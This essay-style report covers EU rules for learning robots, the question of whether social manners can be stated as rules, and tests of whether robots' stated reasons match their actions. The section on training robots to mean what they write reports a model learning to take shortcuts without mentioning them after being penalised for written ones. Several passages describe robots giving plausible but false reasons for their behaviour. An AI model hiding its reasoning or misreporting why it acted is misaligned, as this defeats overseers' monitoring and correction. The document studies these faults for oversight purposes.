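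Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures and expressions, and communicate "what it is going to do and why". So the law does require reasons, but only for planned actions. The duty is towards operators, meaning those who install, run, adjust, clean, maintain, repair or move the machine, so it does not cover a household guest who does none of these things.

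The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess some learning components before sale, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. This rule could cover a learned system that stops the robot before it hits a child, but probably not one that decides when to join a conversation.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets further duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a care home, that uses the system for non-private purposes. Deployers must receive enough information to interpret the system's output, and people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system.

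Under the Act, developers of a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The Act therefore allows something like an approved range of change.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe what happened inside a network.

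Robots will not have to meet the high-risk requirements soon. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of sensitive applications, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery out of the part of the Act where these requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

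### Which robots fall outside these duties

The Machinery Regulation does not cover household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner for the home is therefore exempt, but a model built for professional cleaners in a care home can be covered. Legislators presumably had appliances such as washing machines in mind, and it is unclear whether a humanoid robot that does housework counts as a household appliance.

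The AI Act leaves out much of what makes a robot social. The Digital Omnibus narrows "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems intended only for convenience or user assistance. Learned manners would usually fall into the excluded group, so the Act would leave them out unless the robot's purpose puts it on the list of sensitive uses.

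That list includes emotion recognition, so a companion such as the Familiar, which its makers say interprets facial expressions and tone of voice, may count as high-risk. Even then, the European Union lets a provider keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before they apply and the design does not change significantly. The makers plan to start selling the Familiar in 2027, and if the first European sale comes before 2 December, later units could be exempt too. Ordinary learning at home would probably not end the exemption, because the Act does not treat planned learning as a substantial modification.

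The Act's right to an explanation applies only against deployers, and a family using a robot privately is not one. Its members therefore cannot use the right against one another, or against the manufacturer for what the robot does in their home. A care home is a deployer, but the right covers only listed uses, which may not include deciding which resident's bell to answer first.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone one duty for providers of AI systems that interact directly with people. These providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a robot vacuum cleaner.

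## Whether social skill can be put into words without loss

European law will require some self-evolving machines to tell their operators what they are about to do and why. A robot can explain its manners in this way only if someone can put them into words. Those who see social skill as know-how doubt that anyone can, while supporters of explicit norms assume that someone can. The two sides often confuse three claims: that people do not state their social rules, that they cannot state them even when asked, and that no usable set of rules exists for anyone to state.

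Any of these can be false while another is true. Cyclists cannot state the formula for their turns, but a physicist can. A family that has never mentioned a rule about vacuuming could probably state one if the robot asked.

The claim that people do not state their rules is the easiest to accept but the least important, because people may be able to state rules that they usually leave unspoken. Researchers could test the claim by recording ordinary households and counting how often anyone states a norm before somebody breaks it. They would presumably find that this hardly ever happens. But when Malle and colleagues showed people pictures of libraries and beaches, the participants typed lists of duties and prohibitions within a minute.

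### What people know about their own choices

The best-known evidence that people cannot report their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

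Nisbett and Wilson's review also covers behaviour closer to manners. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. However the researchers phrased the question, people insisted that the others had made no difference. People who only heard the experiments described also expected no difference. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour with the same general theories about causes that an outsider would use, so their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

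One of their experiments shows how people's stated reasons can mislead a robot trained on them. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, and said that these had made them dislike him, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike these traits. Someone who dislikes having a robot in the house might similarly complain that it comes too close, and the robot would learn to keep its distance without becoming any more welcome.

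Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than people's reports. The stocking experiment is also an odd test of insight, since the stockings did not differ in quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the experiment have misidentified what people should be able to introspect on.

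People do much better when they deliberately weigh things up. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, each person reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. In the simplest model of such choices, the value of a home is

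$$\text{value} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_9 x_9$$

where each $x$ describes an attribute and each $w$ is its weight. Software estimated the weights from the choices, allowing for people who took shortcuts, and compared them with the reports. For the average person, the correlation was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when the choices were between films. Decision scientists who heard about the experiments with homes had predicted 0.44.

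People could have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices, as an outsider might. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seemed to know something about their choices that the choices alone did not reveal. People were worse at reporting their method. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which of three common shortcuts they had used, though this was above the 17% or so expected from guessing.

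The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people the list of attributes, whereas a list of reasons for choosing stockings would not have included "it was on the right". People may therefore report well on considerations they knowingly weigh but badly on influences they would never think to list. Manners probably involve both kinds of factor. For example, a host knows that noise matters but may not realise that the robot's angle of approach does too.

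A similar experiment could test whether people can state their social norms. Each person would rate a robot's actions in a hundred scenes and then write down the rules behind the ratings. Someone else would apply those rules to new scenes, which the first person would rate twice, some weeks apart. If the rules predicted the second ratings as well as the first ratings did, putting the norms into words would have lost nothing measurable. If the rules still predicted much less accurately than the first ratings after the person had seen the mistakes and revised the rules, that would be good evidence that people cannot fully state what they know. Perfect prediction would be an unfair standard, since more than half the people in the study by Xu and colleagues changed their answer when asked the same question again.

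### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described moral dumbfounding, in which people hold on to a moral judgement even though they cannot give a reason for it. They told 31 students about a brother and sister, both at college, who sleep together once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. After an interviewer challenged the students' objections, the share who thought the act was acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many people who hear the story eventually say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

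If people often judge this way, a robot that asks its owners for reasons will often get none. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply that the students did have reasons but the interview discouraged them from giving any. They ran a similar interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of those who heard the counterargument changed their minds, and 15 students agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still thought the siblings' act might have bad consequences, which is a good reason to object. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 accepted that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

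Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who condemned the siblings without having a reason. Of 53 students, 14 both believed the story's assurances and thought that breaking a norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. After individual interviews, only one still held these contradictory views.

Royzman and colleagues' criteria for lacking a reason may be too strict, because people can agree with a reason that played no part in their judgement. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, give the example of Pat, who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided. McHugh and colleagues asked 110 people about the siblings and had them write their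 reasons in their own words. Twenty chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". By Royzman and colleagues' criteria, only 14 of the 110 lacked a reason, and none of those 14 had chosen that answer. McHugh and colleagues counted a reason only if the person had both written it and agreed with it. By this standard, 52 people lacked one, and eight of them had chosen that answer.

They also found a good argument for the second standard. Of the 22 people who said the siblings did nothing wrong, 12 had agreed with a principle that should have led them to condemn what the siblings did. Dumbfounding seems to be real but uncommon, since 62% of the whole group said they could give a valid reason.

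*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a report that giving people an attention task made them dumbfounded (unable to give reasons for their judgements) more often, but did not change the judgements themselves. Explaining a judgement apparently takes attention that making it does not. A host busy with guests may manage only "not now" but be able to explain the next morning, so a robot should probably wait until later to ask for reasons.

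Household etiquette also has little in common with incest, which the dumbfounding experiments asked about. Few people would struggle to say why a vacuum cleaner is annoying during a conversation. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the claim that people cannot put everyday manners into words.

### What people's explanations add to their ratings

*GRACE* provides a rough measure of how much information such reasons contain. It uses an enlarged version of MANNERS-DB, in which 9,238 people rated nine household actions by three kinds of robot and explained their ratings. A language model first receives a written description of the scene and estimates how appropriate each action is. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to the rating $k$, its estimate is

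$$\text{score} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

The system uses this score for scenes where people are likely to agree. For other scenes, a second network corrects the score using a person's explanation.

To make the explanations usable, one researcher read 100 of them and picked out nine recurring themes, such as whether people were busy, whether the robot was too close and whether the action was safe. Another language model then labelled every explanation with one of three values for each theme (for example safe, dangerous or not mentioned). Its labels matched the researcher's 95% of the time on a sample of 200. The researchers dropped two themes because too few explanations mentioned them. One was noise, so the labels cannot record that vacuuming is loud. The remaining seven themes allow only 3⁷ = 2,187 different explanations.

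Even so, the explanations helped. These are the results with the language model GPT-4o:

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error (1–5 scale) | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Network trained on the features of the scene | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

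The last two rows are the fair comparison because both cover only ratings that came with a usable explanation. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each method accounts for, which rises from about 22% to 32%. The gain was larger with a weaker language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and seven coarse themes almost made up for the difference between it and the stronger model. The correlation for its corrected scores rose from 0.34 without explanations to 0.55 with them.

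About two thirds of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it comes from inconsistent ratings, and some from information that people wrote down but the seven themes left out, so it can't all be attributed to manners that nobody can put into words.

The gain could also be misleadingly large, because the person who wrote each explanation also gave the ratings that the network has to predict for that scene. Someone who writes that an action is dangerous has nearly revealed a low rating. A stricter test would use a person's explanations in some scenes to predict that person's ratings in others, which is what a robot would have to do.

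GPT-4o had no training on these ratings and received only a description in words, yet its score in the first row is fairly close to that of a network trained on the ratings themselves. Much of what anyone can predict about these manners must therefore be recoverable from existing writing, though a language model does not store it as a list of rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

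GRACE can also infer people's reasons from their ratings. In one scene, a person had given vacuuming a 1 and starting a conversation a 5. From the nine ratings alone, the network inferred that the robot was close to people (probability 0.73) and that the scene was crowded (0.72). The published examples cover only three scenes, but they suggest that people's reasons and ratings are connected in a regular way. Predicting when an explanation would be needed was much harder. On the enlarged dataset, the best program had a balanced accuracy of 56% in identifying scenes where people would disagree, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and human judges managed 45%.

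### The argument that rules have the wrong structure

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that some skills cannot be adequately put into words. If readable rules could describe everything a large language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into if-then rules. But expert systems proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that such rules cannot exist and that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules leave out. Cheng intends the argument to cover robots' physical skills as well.

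The rules that engineers wrote into expert systems after interviewing experts were too weak, as one would expect if experts cannot state everything they know. But this does not show whether rules that a computer extracted from the experts' behaviour, or from a trained network, would also be too weak.

Cheng has a better argument, based on what the paper calls continuous coupling. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pressed. Each quantity depends on all the others, so in Cheng's view if-then rules have the wrong structure for the skill, however many there are. Manners are also coupled in this way to some extent. How close a robot may pass depends on its speed, its noise and whether people are talking, and how much each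 of these matters depends on the others.

But the formula for the cyclist's turn describes a continuous coupling exactly, in one line, even though Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the "discrete" tools that supposedly cannot do this. Cheng concedes that rules are like mosaic tiles copying an oil painting, and that smaller tiles come ever closer without becoming the painting. Coming close is most of what matters for a robot, because if no guest can notice the difference between the robot that follows the rules and the original, the loss has no practical importance. The trained network is also a mosaic, because a digital computer stores each of its numbers to a limited number of places.

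Cheng cites a more modest theorem from earlier work, that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for some inputs. This result is more useful because an engineer can then ask which inputs those are and whether they matter.

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, give a narrower account of what people cannot say. They distinguish knowledge that stays tacit only until someone asks the right question from knowledge that disappears when someone spells it out. Polanyi's example of the second kind was a pianist who falters when he pays attention to his fingers. Chuma and colleagues describe a computer memory with a similar property. If it repairs every clash between stored records, it can report exactly how it reached an answer but has no basis for preferring one route over another. If it leaves the clashes in place, it gains a confidence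 score that ranks the routes, and full repair destroys that score. Even then, they say, one can state the general law behind the score.

The pianist's difficulty should matter less for robots, because engineers can pause and examine a copy of the policy while the original keeps working. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose views Chuma and colleagues summarise, is more pessimistic about knowledge that belongs to a whole community, which presumably includes manners. He did not expect it to become explicit in the foreseeable future, but this forecast is weaker than Cheng's claim of impossibility.

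### How many rules a norm would need

The size of Cheng's tiles can be worked out. Let each of $d$ features of a scene run from 0 to 1, and let $f(x)$ be the rating that people would give an action in scene $x$. Suppose that the rating changes gradually, so that for any two scenes

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L \times (\text{largest difference in any one feature})$$

for some number $L$. Now cut the range of every feature into $m$ equal steps. Each combination of steps forms a box, and one rule per box gives the rating at its centre. No scene differs from the centre of its box by more than $1/(2m)$ in any feature, so

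$$\text{error} \le \frac{L}{2m}, \qquad \text{number of rules} = m^d$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, $L = 4$ would allow the rating to cross its full range as the features cross theirs. Three steps per feature then guarantee an error of at most two thirds of a point. A finite set of rules can therefore approximate a continuous norm as closely as anyone likes, so Cheng's structural objection fails for norms of this kind.

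However, a full table for the living-room scenes, with three steps for each of the 29 features, would have 3²⁹ entries, or about 6.9 × 10¹³. A person checking one entry per second would need over two million years to check them all. Halving the error would make the table more than 500 million times larger.

A full table is the worst case, in which every feature can change the meaning of every other. If the rating is a sum of simpler parts, far fewer entries are enough:

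| What the rating depends on | Entries, with three steps per feature |
|---|---|
| Three features in combination | 27 |
| All 29 features, each on its own | 87 |
| Every pair of features | 3,654 |
| Every group of three features | 98,658 |
| All 29 features in combination | about 6.9 × 10¹³ |

Coupling therefore makes the rules longer, and how much longer depends on how many features interact at once, which researchers can measure. Some evidence suggests that this number is often small. Tjomsland and colleagues' network predicted people's average ratings fairly well with about 50,000 numbers, far fewer than a table of every combination of features would need. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, only 40% of people's choices were best described by a full weighted sum, and around half of those choosing homes used a single attribute. But people making a hundred quick choices online have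 good reason to simplify, and they may be more careful with their guests.

Even an exact table could leave out part of the norm, because none of these 29 features describes conversation. That loss happens when engineers choose the features, before anyone writes a rule.

Small errors in a rating can also change what a robot does. A robot that acts when a score passes a threshold may reverse its decision over a tenth of a point, so engineers who replace a policy with rules need to compare actions as well as scores. For a decision tree with at most $k$ endings, the loss is

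$$\text{loss}(k) = \text{performance of the policy} - \text{performance of the best such tree}$$

After the toy robot's night of replayed training, the tree that checks only for music is wrong when guests are present without music, and no other single-question tree matches the robot in more than three of the four scenes. A tree with two questions matches it in all four. But if guests come without music on only 5% of evenings, the music-only tree will still score 95%. An engineer might accept that loss as small, although the tree is wrong on every one of those evenings. Manners depend heavily on such exceptions, so a tree can score well on average and still miss most of the robot's tact.

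Suppose researchers extracted fifty readable rules from a trained policy, then tested the rules and the policy in new scenes with plenty of exceptions. If the people in those scenes found the two equally considerate and could use the rules to predict what the robot would do, that would refute the claim that no usable rules exist, at least for that kind of situation. A failure would prove less, since somebody might still find better rules. It would help to repeat the test with ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand rules. If the loss disappeared only when the list was too long for anyone to read, the defenders of know-how would be right for practical purposes, even though the rules existed.

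## Whether a robot's stated reasons match what drives it

A robot that speaks through a language model can give a reason for anything it does, even if nobody could write its policy down as rules. Suppose a care robot swings wide around a visitor in a hallway. When she asks why, it says it kept its distance because she "seemed uncomfortable". But the robot might have swung just as wide around a coat stand, in which case her apparent discomfort would not explain its path.

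People misreport their reasons too, but a tester can check a robot's by repeating the encounter with one detail changed.

### Where the words come from

How far the visitor should trust the answer depends partly on how engineers connected the robot's language to its movement. In the simplest arrangement, one model both chooses the action and explains it. *Social-LLaVA* presents such a model for robots that move among people. When someone approaches in a narrow passage, the model outputs some reasoning, a decision to halt and give way, and an explanation that this "ensures safety and comfort for both the individual and myself". A robot presumably has no comfort to protect, so part of that explanation comes from how people talk rather than from what made the robot stop.

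Using the same model to choose a robot's actions and to explain them does not ensure that the explanations are accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, argues that a model generates explanations by the same process as its answers, without any information about how that process works. If someone asks such a model why the robot moved away, it may give a likely reason, whether or not it is the real one.

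Engineers can also use one system to control the robot and a separate language model to explain its behaviour from logs or observations. The language model may never receive the real cause of an action, and it tends to give the most expected motive instead. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested this with simulated rescue robots. Some dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. In some situations, both kinds would make the same move. GPT-4, given a record of the robot's situations and actions, then described the robot as heading for a rescue. In 20 such cases with exploring robots, it never identified the strategy correctly. It was right 90% of the time when the record was replaced with the relevant path through a decision tree that imitated the robot. A language model explaining the hallway robot could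 easily make the same mistake and cite discomfort, because that is why a polite person would step back.

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) reduce the guesswork by giving each part of a home-assistance robot its own explainer. A question about a wrong turn goes to a language model that reads mainly the navigation logs. A question about why the robot recommended a certain pizza goes to a program that ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice. Across 180 combinations of situation and question, this arrangement identified the root cause significantly more often than explainers that handled the whole robot at once, and its explanations contained fewer false claims. Logs are well suited to explaining failures such as a blocked route, but they are less useful for explaining a learned habit of keeping away from someone, because they may record the distance without the reason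 for it.

A third kind of robot writes out its reasoning before it moves. *SocialNav* (2025) describes one with four legs that considers safety first, then social rules, then efficiency, before each movement. Such a model works in two stages:

$$c \sim \pi(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid c, x)$$

Some robots produce written reasoning $c$ from their inputs $x$, such as camera images, and then produce the action $a$ from both $c$ and $x$. Because the reasoning comes first, it can't have been made up afterwards to justify the action. But since the network also has the images when it produces the action, it may learn during training to choose actions from the images and ignore the text.

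### Testing one stated reason

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a language model's faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By this standard, the visitor's apparent discomfort should affect how much room the robot gives her. A tester can check this in five steps.

1. Record the encounter, the robot's distance from the visitor and the reason it gives.
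2. Repeat the encounter unchanged, say 20 times, because the movement and the answer may both vary by chance.
3. Change only what the robot named. An actor stands on the same spot in the same clothes, but looks relaxed instead of tense.
4. Go back to the tense version and change something the robot did not mention, such as the walking stick in her hand.
5. Ask for the reason again each time, to find out whether the words change along with the movement.

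The effect of each feature is

$$\text{effect} = \text{average distance in the original} - \text{average distance with that feature changed}$$

Suppose the test gives these results:

| Encounter | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Tense visitor with a walking stick (the original) | 1.5 m |
| Relaxed visitor with a walking stick | 1.5 m |
| Tense visitor without a walking stick | 0.9 m |

The effect of discomfort is zero and the effect of the stick is 0.6 metres, so the robot's reason appears to be false. If the distance typically varies by 0.2 metres between runs, with 20 runs of each version, the standard error of a difference is 0.2 × √(2/20), or about 0.06 metres. The stick's effect is about ten times that size, which chance would hardly ever produce.

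A robot that gives a visitor room because she has a stick will crowd an anxious visitor who has none. The first visitor may not care why the robot gave her room, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats correct behaviour "for the wrong internal reasons" as a kind of misalignment, partly because it makes failures hard to anticipate.

Other results are harder to interpret. If both features matter, the robot's stated reason is true but incomplete. If neither seems to matter, the robot may keep away from anyone who looks tense or carries a stick, so when one cue is removed, the other is still enough to keep it away. The tester then has to change both at once.

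The word "seemed" also complicates the test. If the robot comes closer to the relaxed actor, its reason passes, but it may have inferred her discomfort from the fact that she looked away, as people often do when they are tense. The tester should also have her look away while she is at ease, and look at the robot while she is uncomfortable. If the robot's distance depends on where she looks in both cases, it faithfully reported a mistaken impression. "Because you looked away" would have been more accurate and would have let her correct the impression.

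When a robot writes its reasoning before it moves, a tester can also check whether the text affects the movement by editing it, for example by replacing "uncomfortable" with "relaxed" while the visitor stays tense. The text might name the right cause and still have no effect, because the visitor's face could influence the text and the movement separately. In that case the text would still tell the visitor what the robot reacted to, but a carer couldn't correct the robot's movement by correcting its reasoning.

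### Experiments on robots that write before they act

The closest experiments to this test involve self-driving cars and robot arms rather than manners. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasoning of four driving models while the camera images stayed the same. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right", for instance. A model could react to any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

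$$\text{effect of meaning} = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a)$$

Here $a$ is the path the car plans with its own reasoning, and $D$ is the average distance between two planned paths. To make the models comparable, the researchers expressed each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking out the cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler had an average effect of 15.7%, but changing its meaning had an effect of only 3.3%. These models seem to depend on having some text there, but not much on its meaning. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%.

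Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images, which is close to changing the feature in the robot's stated reason. If the stated reason for moving over was a stopped truck, they erased the truck and ran the model again. The missing object never appeared in the new reasoning, but the planned path did not always match that reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasoning changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its planned path stayed about the same. They do not report how often this happened.

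They also compared each model's stated direction with the side on which its planned path ended. On one set of scenes, the two matched in 187 of 202 cases for AutoVLA and in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which is about what chance would give. Some of those mismatches may not be real contradictions, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up further to the right.

AutoVLA's results show why testers need to edit a model's stated reasoning as well as compare it with the model's actions. The direction stated in AutoVLA's reasoning predicts its path very well, but changing the meaning of that reasoning usually makes little difference to the path. The reasoning and the path probably both follow from the images and driving instruction the model receives.

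Editing the reasoning of other models can have practical benefits. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a separate program to predict when a model's reasoning was going wrong and steer the reasoning towards better wording. With Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. In 300 simulated drives that the original model had handled badly, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, they fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that contradictory reasoning did not change the same model's path at all, but tested this on only one scene.

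Karnik and colleagues had much less success with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Their program raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed 78% of its tasks, about the same as before. When the model's own, unsteered reasoning mentioned an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved the stated way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in 76.1%. The researchers checked only the next ten steps, so some of the motionless grippers may still have been on their way to the object, but this less easily explains the opposite movements. In a separate test of 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with the model's own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all, differences that could be due to chance.

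It would be easy to conclude that DeepThinkVLA ignores what it writes. But Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made the same model's reasoning matter a great deal. They used ten tasks that all start from the same tabletop scene, so the image does not reveal which one the arm should do. Then they swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both:

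| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the wrong instruction. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the test that it would recover nearly all of the loss, leaving a gap of 5 to 15 points, but the gap was 38. In three other groups of tasks, where the arm depends less on language to identify its goal, wrong names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

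The two sets of results are consistent if the text matters mainly when the robot has no other way to tell what to do. Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern for the instructions people give robots. In the hallway, the camera already shows the visitor and the space around her, so the written reason may have little effect on the distance. A single test also can't establish that a robot's reasoning is faithful in general, because the same model can depend on its written reasons in one task and not in another.

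### Training robots to mean what they write

Developers have tried to make robots' actions match their words. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Karnik and colleagues describe its solution as choosing, from several possible actions, one that follows the written plan. This consistency is useful. People tend to feel bound by a reason once they have given it, and here software enforces the commitment. But the plan may still contain a false reason. A robot that has written "she seems uncomfortable, so I will give her room" would reliably give her room, even if it wrote the sentence because of her stick rather than any sign of discomfort.

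*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), by the arm's developers, reports that training a model to imitate written reasoning is not enough. When conditions changed, a model trained this way lost 32.0 percentage points of performance, about the same as the 31.6 lost by a model with no reasoning. The developers therefore added trial-and-error training that rewards the reasoning and the actions together when a task succeeds. Karnik and colleagues report that after this training the gripper still moved against the model's stated intention more often than with it, so rewarding success did not reliably link the reasoning to the actions.

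Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, reward a driving model directly for consistency. The model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path. A second model makes five checks: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the model passed all five checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32.

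Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass all five checks, provided that the checker makes no mistakes. But a model could pass by writing a consistent story while calculating its path in some other way. The researchers therefore also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and looked for cases where both the reasoning and the path responded properly. Their model managed this in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%), so the 1.6-fold improvement they report comes from a difference of about two scenes.

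Rewarding or penalising what a robot writes about its reasons could teach it to hide them, a risk already seen in general-purpose language models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it mentioned in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If developers punished a care robot for writing that it avoids people with walking sticks, it might learn to write about comfort instead.

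### Explanations fitted to the person who hears them

In *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue that a robot should not give everyone the same kind of explanation, especially when foundation models direct it. Earlier social robots mostly learned to adapt from small studies, so their designers knew roughly which people and situations the explanations had to suit. A foundation model is trained on text and images from across the internet and is then used with people of every age, ability and background. By default, it tends to produce one generic kind of explanation, which may be too complicated for a child and useless to someone who cannot see the screen.

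But if the same model also adapts the explanations, they will reflect its assumptions. Doğan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tells someone, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The listener is neurodivergent (autistic, for example), and the model has learned mainly from the behaviour of people who are not. It may classify an unusual gaze or tone of voice as a sign of distress. The explanation then reinforces the bias and makes it harder to notice, because it presents the robot's misjudgement as concern for the listener.

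This is how explanations produced after the fact can become, in their words, "performative rationalisations". The model has normative commitments, or built-in judgements about what is normal or proper, and one of them here is that a comfortable person looks at whoever is in front of them. The robot never states this commitment, so the listener cannot dispute it. She can only say whether she was uncomfortable, and the robot has already told her that she seemed so. The robot may likewise judge people from Indigenous communities and speakers of underrepresented languages by a standard it treats as universal.

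Doğan and colleagues also see a political problem. Developers can point to the size and supposed neutrality of the training data and spread responsibility among many suppliers, while a few companies keep control of the model. The people worst represented in the data then suffer most of the harm.

They make four recommendations for developers. The first is to choose the form of an explanation to suit the user and the situation. A child with a language disorder might get short sentences and pictures, while someone who is upset might get a brief answer. The second is to design the explanations with the people who will hear them, who should help decide what the robot explains, when, and in how much detail. The third is to adapt explanations in layers, starting with groups of similar users and refining the explanations as more data comes in. A robot that moves between classrooms, for example,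 could not have a separately trained model for every child. The fourth is to combine foundation models with smaller, carefully chosen datasets that represent neglected groups fairly, instead of just adding more data.

The second recommendation would probably help the hallway robot most. Autistic people who helped to design it could immediately point out that looking away does not mean discomfort. Layered adaptation could also help but carries more risk, since assigning people to groups requires sensitive information and may replace one wrong assumption with another. Doğan and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with an imagined assistive robot but do not test them. They also accept that explanations alone cannot solve structural problems.

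Tailoring explanations to the listener may also make a robot appear more competent than it is. Doğan and colleagues therefore want robots to claim only what they can reliably justify, make their uncertainty clear, and sometimes wait to be asked before explaining. They consider it an open and largely unexplored question how to personalise explanations while keeping them faithful to the model.

### Keeping the facts fixed

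The most promising approach is to settle the content of an explanation before adapting its wording. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) recommends this order to avoid having to choose between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly ones that have little connection to what the model did.

Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, built such a system for software that predicts diabetes and loan defaults. A conventional explanation tool first works out which factors influenced a prediction and what would have changed it. A language model then puts these results into words according to four settings between 0 and 1: how technical, how long, how deep and how practical the explanation should be. The user's comments change the settings by the rule

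$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,\Delta$$

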